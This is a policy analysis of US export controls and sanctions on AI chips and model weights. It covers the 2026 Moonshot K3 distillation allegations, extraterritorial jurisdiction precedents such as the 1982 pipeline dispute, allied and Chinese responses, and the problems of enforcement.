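The US government had considered listing Chinese developers well before Moonshot released K3. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency committee had approved in 2025 the addition of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The administration held back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

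Meanwhile, American developers were complaining about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying* claims that distillation by Chinese companies violates both US export controls and Anthropic's terms. The claim about Anthropic's terms is easier to support, because BIS had long held that using hosted software without receiving any code was not an export.

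In April a White House memorandum called foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the same month, by 43 votes to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would create a public list of companies that extract capabilities from closed American models, and would authorise the government to put them on the Entity List or sanction them, according to FDD Action (2026). Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. A developer could therefore affect who faces sanctions by rewriting its own terms.

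Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model so far, and its performance was close to that of the best American models. Four days later Axios reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, though officials distanced themselves from the report. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction companies responsible for theft, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He soon added on X that both sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

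On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 on a large scale and obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Stan (2026), in *White House*, identified the hardware as GB300 servers that Moonshot had acquired and accessed in Thailand.

Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. Researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to use them. Anthropic's June shutdown of Fable lasted until at least 30 June, 16 days before Moonshot announced K3. That would leave little time to use Fable's answers in the main training run of such a large model. The timing doesn't rule out distillation, because developers usually do it in a later, much shorter stage of training, and Moonshot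 could have collected answers before the shutdown. Anthropic's February account is evidence about Moonshot's conduct, but it doesn't cover K3, which came out five months later.

A joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, published on 23 July, found K3 well below other frontier models in cyber capabilities. This is weak evidence that Moonshot did not copy Fable wholesale. It could still have copied only Fable's skill at ordinary programming.

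Whether the chips were supplied legally depends largely on whether Moonshot bought the servers or rented access to them. If it bought them through an intermediary, somebody probably broke BIS's rule on supplying advanced chips for companies headquartered in China. If it rented time on a Thai company's servers, the transaction may have been lawful in July, four months before the data-centre rule. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for training, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Neither buying nor renting the servers would have put the weights under US jurisdiction, and Moonshot published them on 27 July.

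China's Ministry of Commerce replied the same day. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and were undercut by the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models too. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But K2.5 was openly available, and Washington's complaint is about using fake accounts to covertly collect answers from closed models.

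That distinction also affects the legal basis for sanctions. IAPS suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which covers significant theft of trade secrets. Moonshot could respond that the model's answers are not secret because Anthropic sells them to the public. The government would have to argue that millions of answers together reveal something about the model that no ordinary customer learns. That argument is plausible, but nobody outside the government can judge it without published evidence of what Moonshot took.

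American companies mostly opposed broad restrictions. Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026) reported that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies had signed a letter against banning Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed what appears to be a separate letter against broad restrictions on open models. Many of these companies gain from open models because they use them or sell the chips and cloud services that run them.

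### Liability for hosting Chinese models

By early September the administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma. Such an order would address the main weakness of an Entity List designation, which does not restrict the American companies that distribute a model. It would also affect far more users than a ban on downloads, since few people own enough chips to run a model as large as K3 themselves.

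The obvious legal basis for the order is IEEPA, but its exemption for informational materials is again a problem. The government would also need to identify a foreign interest in what the host does. If an American company downloads a free model and keeps all the revenue from selling access to it, the Chinese developer may have no such interest. K3's licence could help the government show one, because it requires the largest hosts to make a deal with Moonshot.

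An order that applied only to covertly distilled models would be easier to justify than one covering every Chinese model. It would also be harder to apply, because a host can find out where a developer is based but usually can't find out which models' answers the developer used as training data.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had listed or sanctioned Moonshot or DeepSeek, or that the President had signed an order on hosting. The distillation bill had not moved beyond the committee in July and does not appear to have become law. The November listings of Megaspeed and the other six companies concerned chip supply, although one of the seven is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

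Every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models concerns the government's own use and purchasing. The defence act of December 2025 bars the Pentagon, with some waivers, from using AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The ban also covers developers on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List (Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*), and that list includes the Entity List. Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List would therefore change little at the Pentagon, but a French developer could lose American defence business if it were added.

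### Both tools in Cases B and C

In both cases a Chinese company has published its weights. The table shows what an American company could then do without a licence, assuming it has no reason to suspect a military or intelligence use.

| What the American company does | Developer on the Entity List | Developer under blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a copy it already has | Allowed | Probably allowed |
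| Downloads a newly published version | Allowed | Allowed if weights are informational materials; otherwise doubtful |
| Pays the developer for API access | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Sends the developer an unpublished improvement | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Rents the developer existing chips abroad | Probably allowed below the November rule's threshold | Prohibited |

A listing would mainly affect the Case B developer's ability to buy chips for itself. Suppliers would need a licence to send it even one American server. The Malaysian data centre could probably keep renting it existing chips below the November rule's threshold, since a rental does not deliver an item to the developer.

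Sanctions would disrupt the training much more. The American engineer in Kuala Lumpur would have to leave her job or get Treasury's permission to stay, even if the company had no connection with the Chinese army. The Malaysian operator is not a US person and could in principle accept yuan. But Treasury could sanction it too for supporting the developer, and it buys American chips and probably borrows from banks that need access to dollars. Most operators in that position would drop the developer.

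In Case C, neither tool would do much to stop training on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. A listing would take away whatever American software and equipment the company still uses. Under sanctions, it would mostly lose foreign customers. In May, Moonshot raised $2 billion from investors, about ten times the annual revenue it was then reporting, according to Fortune. A company with that much funding can survive the loss of its American customers for some time. The loss would hurt more as sales grew, and Moonshot's API revenue has reportedly tripled since it released K3.

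Sanctions could also make publishing less convenient. Many Chinese developers post their weights on Hugging Face, an American website. Hugging Face would probably close a sanctioned developer's account, because running the account is a service to the developer. The developer could post the same file on a Chinese site within hours. If an American with no connection to the developer then uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, Treasury would have a weaker case for removing it, because Hugging Face would not be providing a service to the developer.

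American companies already build on these models. Fortune reports that the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work. A listing would not require either company to change anything. Under sanctions, a company that runs the weights on its own machines could probably continue, but one that pays the developer for access would have to stop or move to an American host.

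A large American host would be in the worst position if the model had a licence like K3's. It could not negotiate the required agreement with a sanctioned developer, and would breach the licence without one. The developer would struggle to enforce the licence in an American court, and could not collect damages without Treasury's permission. A cautious host would still probably remove the model.

A hospital in Brazil could keep downloading and running the weights under either tool, and no American law would apply to the download itself. If the hospital paid a sanctioned developer for API access in dollars, an American bank would probably block the payment, and the hospital could be liable for causing the bank to handle it. Paying in yuan would avoid the American bank, but the hospital's own bank might refuse the payment if the US government had also threatened foreign banks that deal with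 the developer.

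## How allies and China respond

A foreign company that needs dollars or American chips may obey US rules even if it thinks they are unlawful. Its government can adopt similar controls, object to the US ones, forbid the company to obey them, or look for suppliers the United States cannot cut off. International law limits when one state may regulate conduct in another, and this partly determines which of these responses the government can justify.

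### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, distinguishes a state's authority to decide disputes from its authority to enforce its laws, and both differ from its authority to make laws. BIS can write a rule about weights stored in Stockholm, but it can't send agents to seize them without Sweden's consent. In practice, it can punish the owner only if the owner has assets in the United States or wants to keep trading with Americans.

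In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice suggested that a state may make rules about conduct abroad unless international law forbids it. National courts have mostly been stricter, asking the state to show a recognised ground for such rules. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, takes territory as the starting point but accepts that a state may sometimes have good reason to act beyond it.

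The territorial principle lets the United States regulate the export of a file from a server in Virginia. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so the United States has a strong legal basis for forbidding an American engineer in Kuala Lumpur to help Chinese military intelligence. Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate foreign conduct that does substantial harm inside its territory, such as price-fixing by foreign suppliers. The protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten a state's security or basic functions, such as counterfeiting its currency, even before any harm occurs.

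Use of a state's technology is not one of these four grounds for jurisdiction. If the United States claims authority over a foreign product because American technology helped to make it, it has to fit the claim under one of the four or persuade other states to accept a fifth. The United States made such a claim in 1982, and its allies rejected it.

### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union planned to triple its gas exports to Western Europe through a new pipeline from Siberia. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the Reagan administration and European governments were sharply divided over it. The administration feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas and that the sales would earn Moscow foreign currency.

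After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European manufacturers could still supply the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, so on 22 June 1982 the Commerce Department extended the controls to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. The controls now also covered foreign-made equipment based on American technical data, even if the manufacturer had licensed the data years before. Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that made turbine rotors under licence from General Electric, could no longer supply them for the pipeline without breaking US rules. The 1982 restriction on equipment based on American technical data closely resembles today's foreign direct product rule.

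The European Community's *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) called the extension unlawful under international law. The Community argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a state cannot base authority over people abroad on the goods or technology they hold. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *EC says US pipeline ban afoul of international law* (1982), the Community also questioned whether technological links with American companies were worth having if Washington could cancel the contracts at any time.

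European governments then ordered companies to defy the United States. France required Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors. Britain used its 1980 Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid several companies from complying with the American controls. In response, the Commerce Department cut off American goods and technology to the companies that delivered.

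One dispute reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect ground vibrations, for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver because of the embargo, and the buyer sued. The case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists nationality, the protective principle and the effects doctrine among the issues.

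In September 1982 the district court in The Hague held that none of the grounds for American jurisdiction supported applying the embargo to Sensor. Sensor was a Dutch company because it was incorporated under Dutch law, both by the court's reasoning and under a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States. The court did not think the protective principle covered the American wish to put pressure on Moscow, which was a matter of foreign policy. It also found that a Dutch company's sale of geophones had no direct effect inside the United States, and it ordered Sensor to deliver them.

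Reagan lifted the controls in November 1982, saying that the allies had agreed to work towards a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union. France denied being party to any such agreement. In 1985 Congress passed a statute restricting the President's power to break existing contracts through foreign policy controls. ECRA has since replaced that statute.

The precedent is narrow because the embargo applied to Sensor through its American ownership, so the court did not have to decide whether jurisdiction can follow technology. The United States also withdrew the controls without conceding that they were unlawful. The episode is therefore better evidence of what allied governments can achieve by jointly ordering their companies to disobey than of whether such controls are legal.

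### Following American technology into a model

The French company in Case A has no American owner, and its weights have never been in the United States. Its chips may never have been there either, if a foundry in Taiwan made them from an American design. Territory and nationality therefore give Washington very little basis for jurisdiction. The effects doctrine is not much better, because an Indian bank's use of the model would have to cause direct and foreseeable harm in the United States.

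The remaining basis is the protective principle. The United States can argue that a powerful model in the wrong hands could help someone build a weapon or attack its infrastructure, and that it must act before an attack happens. This is a more serious claim than the one in *Sensor*, which involved instruments for finding oil. But its strength depends on who gets the model and what the model can do. The argument is strong for a sale to a Chinese military laboratory but weak for a sale to a bank, so BIS's list-based rules are easier to defend than section 734.9(l), the removed 2025 rule that covered every buyer in the world.

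Washington could also argue that it may attach lasting conditions to the technology because it could have blocked the export altogether. A licensee that signs such conditions has at least agreed to them, but a Swedish developer that bought servers from a reseller probably did not agree to any conditions on the models it would train.

| US measure | Best ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to send weights out of the United States | Territory | Little, apart from the US constitutional questions |
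| Limits on US persons' support and investments | Nationality | Foreign subsidiaries, as in *Sensor* |
| Worldwide rule for advanced chips | Protection of the state | It also covers sales to harmless buyers |
| Section 734.9(l), now removed | Protection of the state | The same, and the weights are a further step from the US technology |
| Threat to close a foreign bank's US accounts | Territory | It uses access to US banks to control conduct elsewhere |

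US regulators seem to have learned from the dispute over subsidiaries. Section 744.6 does not treat an American company's Malaysian subsidiary as a US person, and the outbound investment rules put the duty to comply on the American parent.

The legal argument matters less than it did in 1982 because companies often comply with US rules regardless. AEB's *Extraterritorial applications in export controls* describes companies that apply US re-export law out of fear and uncertainty, partly because they do not know what penalties a foreign authority might impose. Such companies may give up lawful sales.

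### Allies that write their own controls

Since 2022 the United States has often avoided disputes with allies over extraterritorial controls by exempting countries that adopt similar ones. Its foreign direct product rules for Russia and Belarus did not apply to goods from listed partners, including the whole EU, because those partners had imposed comparable restrictions. South Korea was not on the first list, but after it announced its own controls, Washington agreed to exempt it in early March 2022, about a week after the rules appeared.

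BIS did something similar for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, when it added new foreign direct product rules (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). It exempted equipment exported from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which already had national controls on such machines. It did not exempt equipment exported from South Korea or Taiwan.

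The exemption changes which government makes the licensing decision. In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its own licensing to some older ASML machines that the United States had been licensing, so ASML began applying to the Dutch government instead. A French control on model weights could have the same effect in Case A. France would decide whether the Indian bank may have the file, based on its authority over the French company rather than on where the chips came from.

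This works only if the ally is willing. The United States presumably exempts an ally from the direct product rule because it expects the ally to make roughly the same decisions it would, and it can still threaten to apply the rule if the ally is more lenient. South Korea's quick policy change in 2022 could reflect agreement about Russia, fear of disruption to its exporters, or both.

### Protests against the 2025 country list

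The AI Diffusion Rule offered no such bargain, and it left most EU members off its list of trusted countries. On the day BIS released it, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on some member states' access to advanced chips. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, one of the excluded members, also objected.

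The division was awkward for the EU because goods and software move freely between member states, and companies in Warsaw and Berlin follow the same EU export control regulation.

The protests, like industry's complaints, were mostly about chips, and there is little sign that any government objected specifically to the claim over foreign-made weights.

The protests may have contributed to BIS's decision to drop the rule four months later, but by then a new administration had taken office, and industry also wanted the rule gone. In April, Hoefer (2025) warned in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* that allies who found US policy unpredictable might start building AI beyond its reach.

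### What the EU blocking statute forbids

The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply, directly or through a subsidiary, with the foreign laws listed in its annex. France and Britain gave companies similar orders in 1982. The EU adopted the statute in response to American sanctions on companies trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and a company that loses money because of those laws can sue to recover it. A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if disobeying would cause serious damage.

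These rules apply only to the measures listed in the annex, which are specific US measures on Cuba and Iran. The EU added the Iran sanctions to the annex when President Trump restored them in 2018, as Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) recounts. The annex does not include ECRA or the EAR's controls on AI, so a French company may lawfully comply with them. The Commission could propose to add them through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

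If BIS revived its claim over foreign-made weights and the EU listed the new rule under its blocking statute, the company in Case A would break US law by selling to the Indian bank without a licence, and might break EU law by refusing to sell because it had no licence. In a 2021 case about a German telephone company that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that the bank could rely on the blocking statute in a civil suit. If the evidence suggests that a company ended a contract to obey a listed law, the company has to show that it had another reason.

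The experience with Iran suggests that many companies would still choose the American market. Large European companies left Iran after 2018 despite the EU's blocking statute, because losing access to American banks would have cost them more than an EU penalty. The EU would also have to decide whether it wants to protect these exports, since it has its own reasons to keep dangerous models away from hostile states. It had no such reasons to restrict trade with Cuba.

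### Other models after the June shutdown

When Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June 2026 after the Commerce Department's letter, foreign users lost access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how others tried to take advantage. Within days, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

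Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising, but these developers, like Z.ai, must have begun work before the shutdown. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen. These projects reflect a longstanding preference for models that governments can hold and modify themselves.

Use of Chinese open-weight models has also grown. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models, these models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Schiffer reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, and counts more than 200,000 models derived from Qwen. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, and many downloads never lead to a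 product. Low prices explain much of the growth, and most of it came before June, so the figures are better evidence of available substitutes than of a reaction to the letter.

The clearest examples come from outside Europe and Canada, although both have developers that could benefit. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada sell models that customers can run on their own machines, as the Indian bank in Case A wants to do. A foreign government cannot switch off such a copy remotely. But if the developer trained the model on American chips, the customer now depends on American hardware instead of an American model, and the US government could still restrict the chips for the next version.

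A European ministry considering a switch to a Chinese model might worry about hidden faults or political bias. Since June, it would have to weigh those concerns against the chance of losing an American service overnight. The Commerce Department soon lifted the June requirement, but the ministry now knows that it could lose access this way.

### Five countries under a new licence requirement

The November 2026 rule puts much more pressure on governments than the June letter did. Besides its worldwide control on data centres that serve Chinese companies, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security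 adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The exemption gives American companies an advantage. If a Malaysian company and an American one each want 500 chips for universities in Penang, only the Malaysian company needs a licence, even though neither has a Chinese customer.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements on chips or a lower status in the export control system. It may put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Most of these threats rely on US control over its own trade, so Washington does not have to show that Malaysian conduct falls under US jurisdiction. A country could still argue that an import restriction breaks a trade agreement.

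The rule does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that knew of smuggling and did nothing would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether BIS would also include a government that enforced its own laws but had no law against renting chips to Chinese companies.

#### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports a joint statement in which two Singaporean ministries said they did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. The ministries promised action against those who break Singapore's own laws, which is a narrower commitment than enforcing American ones. They were also discussing with US officials how Singaporean companies could get "trusted access" to chips.

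A Thai vice-minister said that the government had prepared for the rule, did not want Thailand to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry. Before the rule existed, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary in the country at the FBI's request.

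#### Malaysia

Malaysia has the most at stake in Case B. In July 2025, it began requiring permits under its own strategic trade law for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips. That law helps stop chips from leaving the country, but a Chinese developer can use them without exporting them by renting them in Johor.

Two days after BIS announced the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to explain how the rule applied to services for third parties. He said Malaysia would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once it had the official requirements, so that they could comply (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

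The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. He would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

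Anwar's statement did not really address the November rule, which restricts advanced chips going to data centres and does not forbid Chinese companies to build factories. He may have been describing wider trade talks. His statement leaves open whether Malaysia would help stop a Malaysian data centre from serving a Beijing developer, which is what BIS most wants to know.

Five days later, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the impact of the restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of jobs (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)). He called the matter quite worrying but under control for now (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

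#### Brazil

Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain than that of the other four countries, which are close to China and have large data centre industries. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule gives no reason and suggests that the most likely one is TikTok's planned data centre, under construction at the port of Pecém. If so, the two parts of the rule are an odd combination. The data-centre control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the one that chooses TikTok's videos, but a non-American operator in Brazil would still need a licence for the chips because of their destination.

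The requirement also affects projects with no link to China. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, says it could reach both the Brazilian federal government's planned supercomputer and private data centres supported by an incentive programme. The government said it was assessing the impact.

France and Britain forbade companies to comply in 1982, but none of the five governments has announced that it will do the same. Doing so would be harder for them, because European companies could build the pipeline equipment themselves, while a Malaysian data centre depends on continued shipments of American chips. The alternative is Huawei's chips, and BIS presumes that using those may also violate US rules.

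### China's laws against foreign controls

China has developed its own means of resisting US rules. Its Ministry of Commerce issued blocking rules in January 2021 that require a Chinese company to report a foreign law that improperly restricts its normal business with a third country. The ministry can then order people not to comply with that law, and a Chinese company can sue someone whose compliance harms it.

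Case B fits these rules well because an American control is interfering with a Chinese developer's business in Malaysia. If the ministry issued an order and the Malaysian operator then cut the developer off, the developer could try to sue in a Chinese court. A judgment would matter to an operator with assets or customers in China, but one that depends on American chips would probably still refuse to serve the developer.

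The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader. It allows China to freeze the assets of people involved in discriminatory measures against it, refuse them visas and forbid dealings with them. It also bars organisations and individuals from implementing such measures or helping to implement them, and lets injured Chinese parties sue.

The Ministry of Commerce invoked that law in May 2025, after BIS issued its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. It warned that anyone who carried out or assisted the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A cloud company with customers in both countries could therefore face a US penalty for using the chips and a Chinese one for publicly refusing to. The company may find it easiest to choose other chips and cite price or performance as the reason.

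China has also tried to reduce its need for American hardware. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, even though it outperformed the domestic chips available to them. Discouraging these purchases slows some developers now in exchange for more demand for Chinese chips.

### China's own foreign-product rule

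In October 2025 China adopted the American method of controlling goods made abroad. Its new rare-earth controls covered certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. They also covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making. The first test resembles the US de minimis rule, but with a far lower threshold, and the second resembles the foreign direct product rule. A foreign magnet assembly worth $10,000 would have been covered if it contained $10 of listed Chinese material, compared with more than $2,500 of controlled US content for most destinations under the American rule.

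China planned to review, case by case, materials for advanced chips or AI research with possible military uses. This could have given Beijing a say in the supply of machines that make the chips used to train American models.

The controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but in November, after a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended them for a year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension ran out, the Ministry of Commerce extended it to 10 January 2027 and gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

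China still requires the export licences it introduced in April 2025 for seven other rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)). It extended a separate suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but kept a ban on sales to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

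China announced the extension for these metals on 24 November, eight days after BIS announced its data-centre rule. The rule therefore did not immediately end the truce, but each extension lasts two months, so Beijing can reconsider quickly if trade talks go badly.

China has copied the method of the US foreign direct product rule and keeps a similar rule ready, so it can hardly call the American rule unlawful in principle. The United States has the same problem if it objects to China's rule. If both countries use these rules repeatedly, other states could become more willing to accept that jurisdiction can follow materials and technology, although so far they have mostly complained.

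### Chinese controls on exporting models

China can also stop AI technology from leaving the country. Since 2020 its catalogue of restricted technology exports has included systems that recommend content based on users' data and some AI technology for interacting with people. Those entries gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. A Chinese developer might need a licence to sell closed weights to a foreign buyer if the model used a listed technology.

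The catalogue has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published weights, and the government has generally encouraged such releases. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying in March that China supports open source to make AI more accessible. Open models win foreign users for Chinese companies that cannot easily match American spending on data centres.

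That could change as the models improve. Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and three months later, in July, Uren reported that China was considering restrictions on open weights. If China required permission to publish, it could stop the releases in Cases B and C far more effectively than the United States can. Its authority over a Chinese company would rest on nationality in Case B and on both nationality and territory in Case C.

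### Allied controls on weights and the Wassenaar Arrangement

No US ally appears to have put model weights on its export control list. The EU added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment to its common list in 2025, but not trained models. In Case A, the French company therefore needs no EU licence to send its weights to an ordinary Indian bank.

EU law could still apply to the sale. Sending software or technology abroad electronically counts as an export under Regulation 2021/821. A company needs permission to export even an unlisted dual-use item if its government tells it that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to certain military uses in an arms-embargoed country. The regulation also lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. France could use that power to write its own control-list entry for weights without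 waiting for the other 26 members, and the company would apply to French officials for permission even though the file is in Sweden.

Canada already enforces a version of American control in its own law. Item 5400 of its Export Control List covers US-origin goods and technology that no other entry covers, although a general permit allows their export to most destinations. The item excludes anything that processing outside the United States has substantially changed in value, form or use. The Canadian company in Case D could argue that its further training made such a change. A light fine-tune would make the argument harder, but it is doubtful whether freely published weights count as controlled technology at all.

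The Wassenaar Arrangement could in principle add closed weights to its control lists. Its 42 members already control some software based on what it does. In 2013 they added "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences, but security researchers objected that the wording covered their ordinary work. The members revised the wording in 2017, and the United States did not put its version into force until 2022. A definition of dangerous models would raise similar problems, and models would change faster than the members could update it.

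Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, like-minded members have increasingly agreed on controls among themselves and adopted them in national law, as they did for quantum computers. They could do the same for weights. Each government would still make its own licensing decisions, so France might approve the sale to the Indian bank even if BIS would have refused it.

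Such an agreement would probably not cover published weights, because Wassenaar's public-domain exemption applies even if the owner keeps the copyright. China is not a member, so neither the exemption nor any new entry would apply to the developers in Cases B and C.

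## Where enforcement breaks down

To enforce a control on foreign-made models, an agency has to discover violations, prove them and punish someone. BIS did all three in its case against Seagate, an American maker of hard drives. In August 2020 the foreign direct product rule for Huawei began to cover drives from foreign plants that used certain US-derived equipment. The only two other hard drive makers stopped selling drives to Huawei. Seagate announced that it would continue, and by September 2021 it had supplied about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. BIS imposed a $300 million penalty, at the time the largest in any case it had settled on its own (BIS 2023).

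The case against Seagate was unusually easy. Seagate had announced its plans publicly and was headquartered in California. BIS never had to prove at a hearing that the foreign plants used equipment derived from listed US technology, because Seagate admitted the conduct and settled. A developer that trained a model abroad in breach of a US control would be harder to catch.

### Finding out about a training run

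A published model's file doesn't record how much computing was used to train it. An investigator can count the weights, but the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token also requires the number of training tokens, which only the developer knows. A model with 500 billion weights takes 4.5×10^25 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens and 2×10^26 on 67 trillion. Two files of the same size could therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold like the one in ECCN 4E091.

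Many recent models also use only some of their weights for each token, and the estimate should count only those. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3×10^24 operations. Counting every weight would make the estimate 18 times as high. DeepSeek's reported chip-hours imply a similar figure, roughly 4×10^24, but both estimates depend on what the developer chose to disclose.

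If the developer keeps its model private, an agency may not know the model exists. It can look for the chips instead, although nobody knows how many are in China. Grunewald and Fist (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The training run in Case B would need about 65,000 H100s for 90 days. The smuggled chips could support several such runs if the high estimate is right, but not even one if the low estimate is.

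Some of the best recent evidence came from reporters. The New York Times found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at Chinese companies linked to a former Megaspeed executive and her family (The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026). The companies had pledged the machines as collateral for loans, and filings with China's central bank listed their serial numbers. The reporters matched those numbers to records on the websites of two server makers, Super Micro and Gigabyte.

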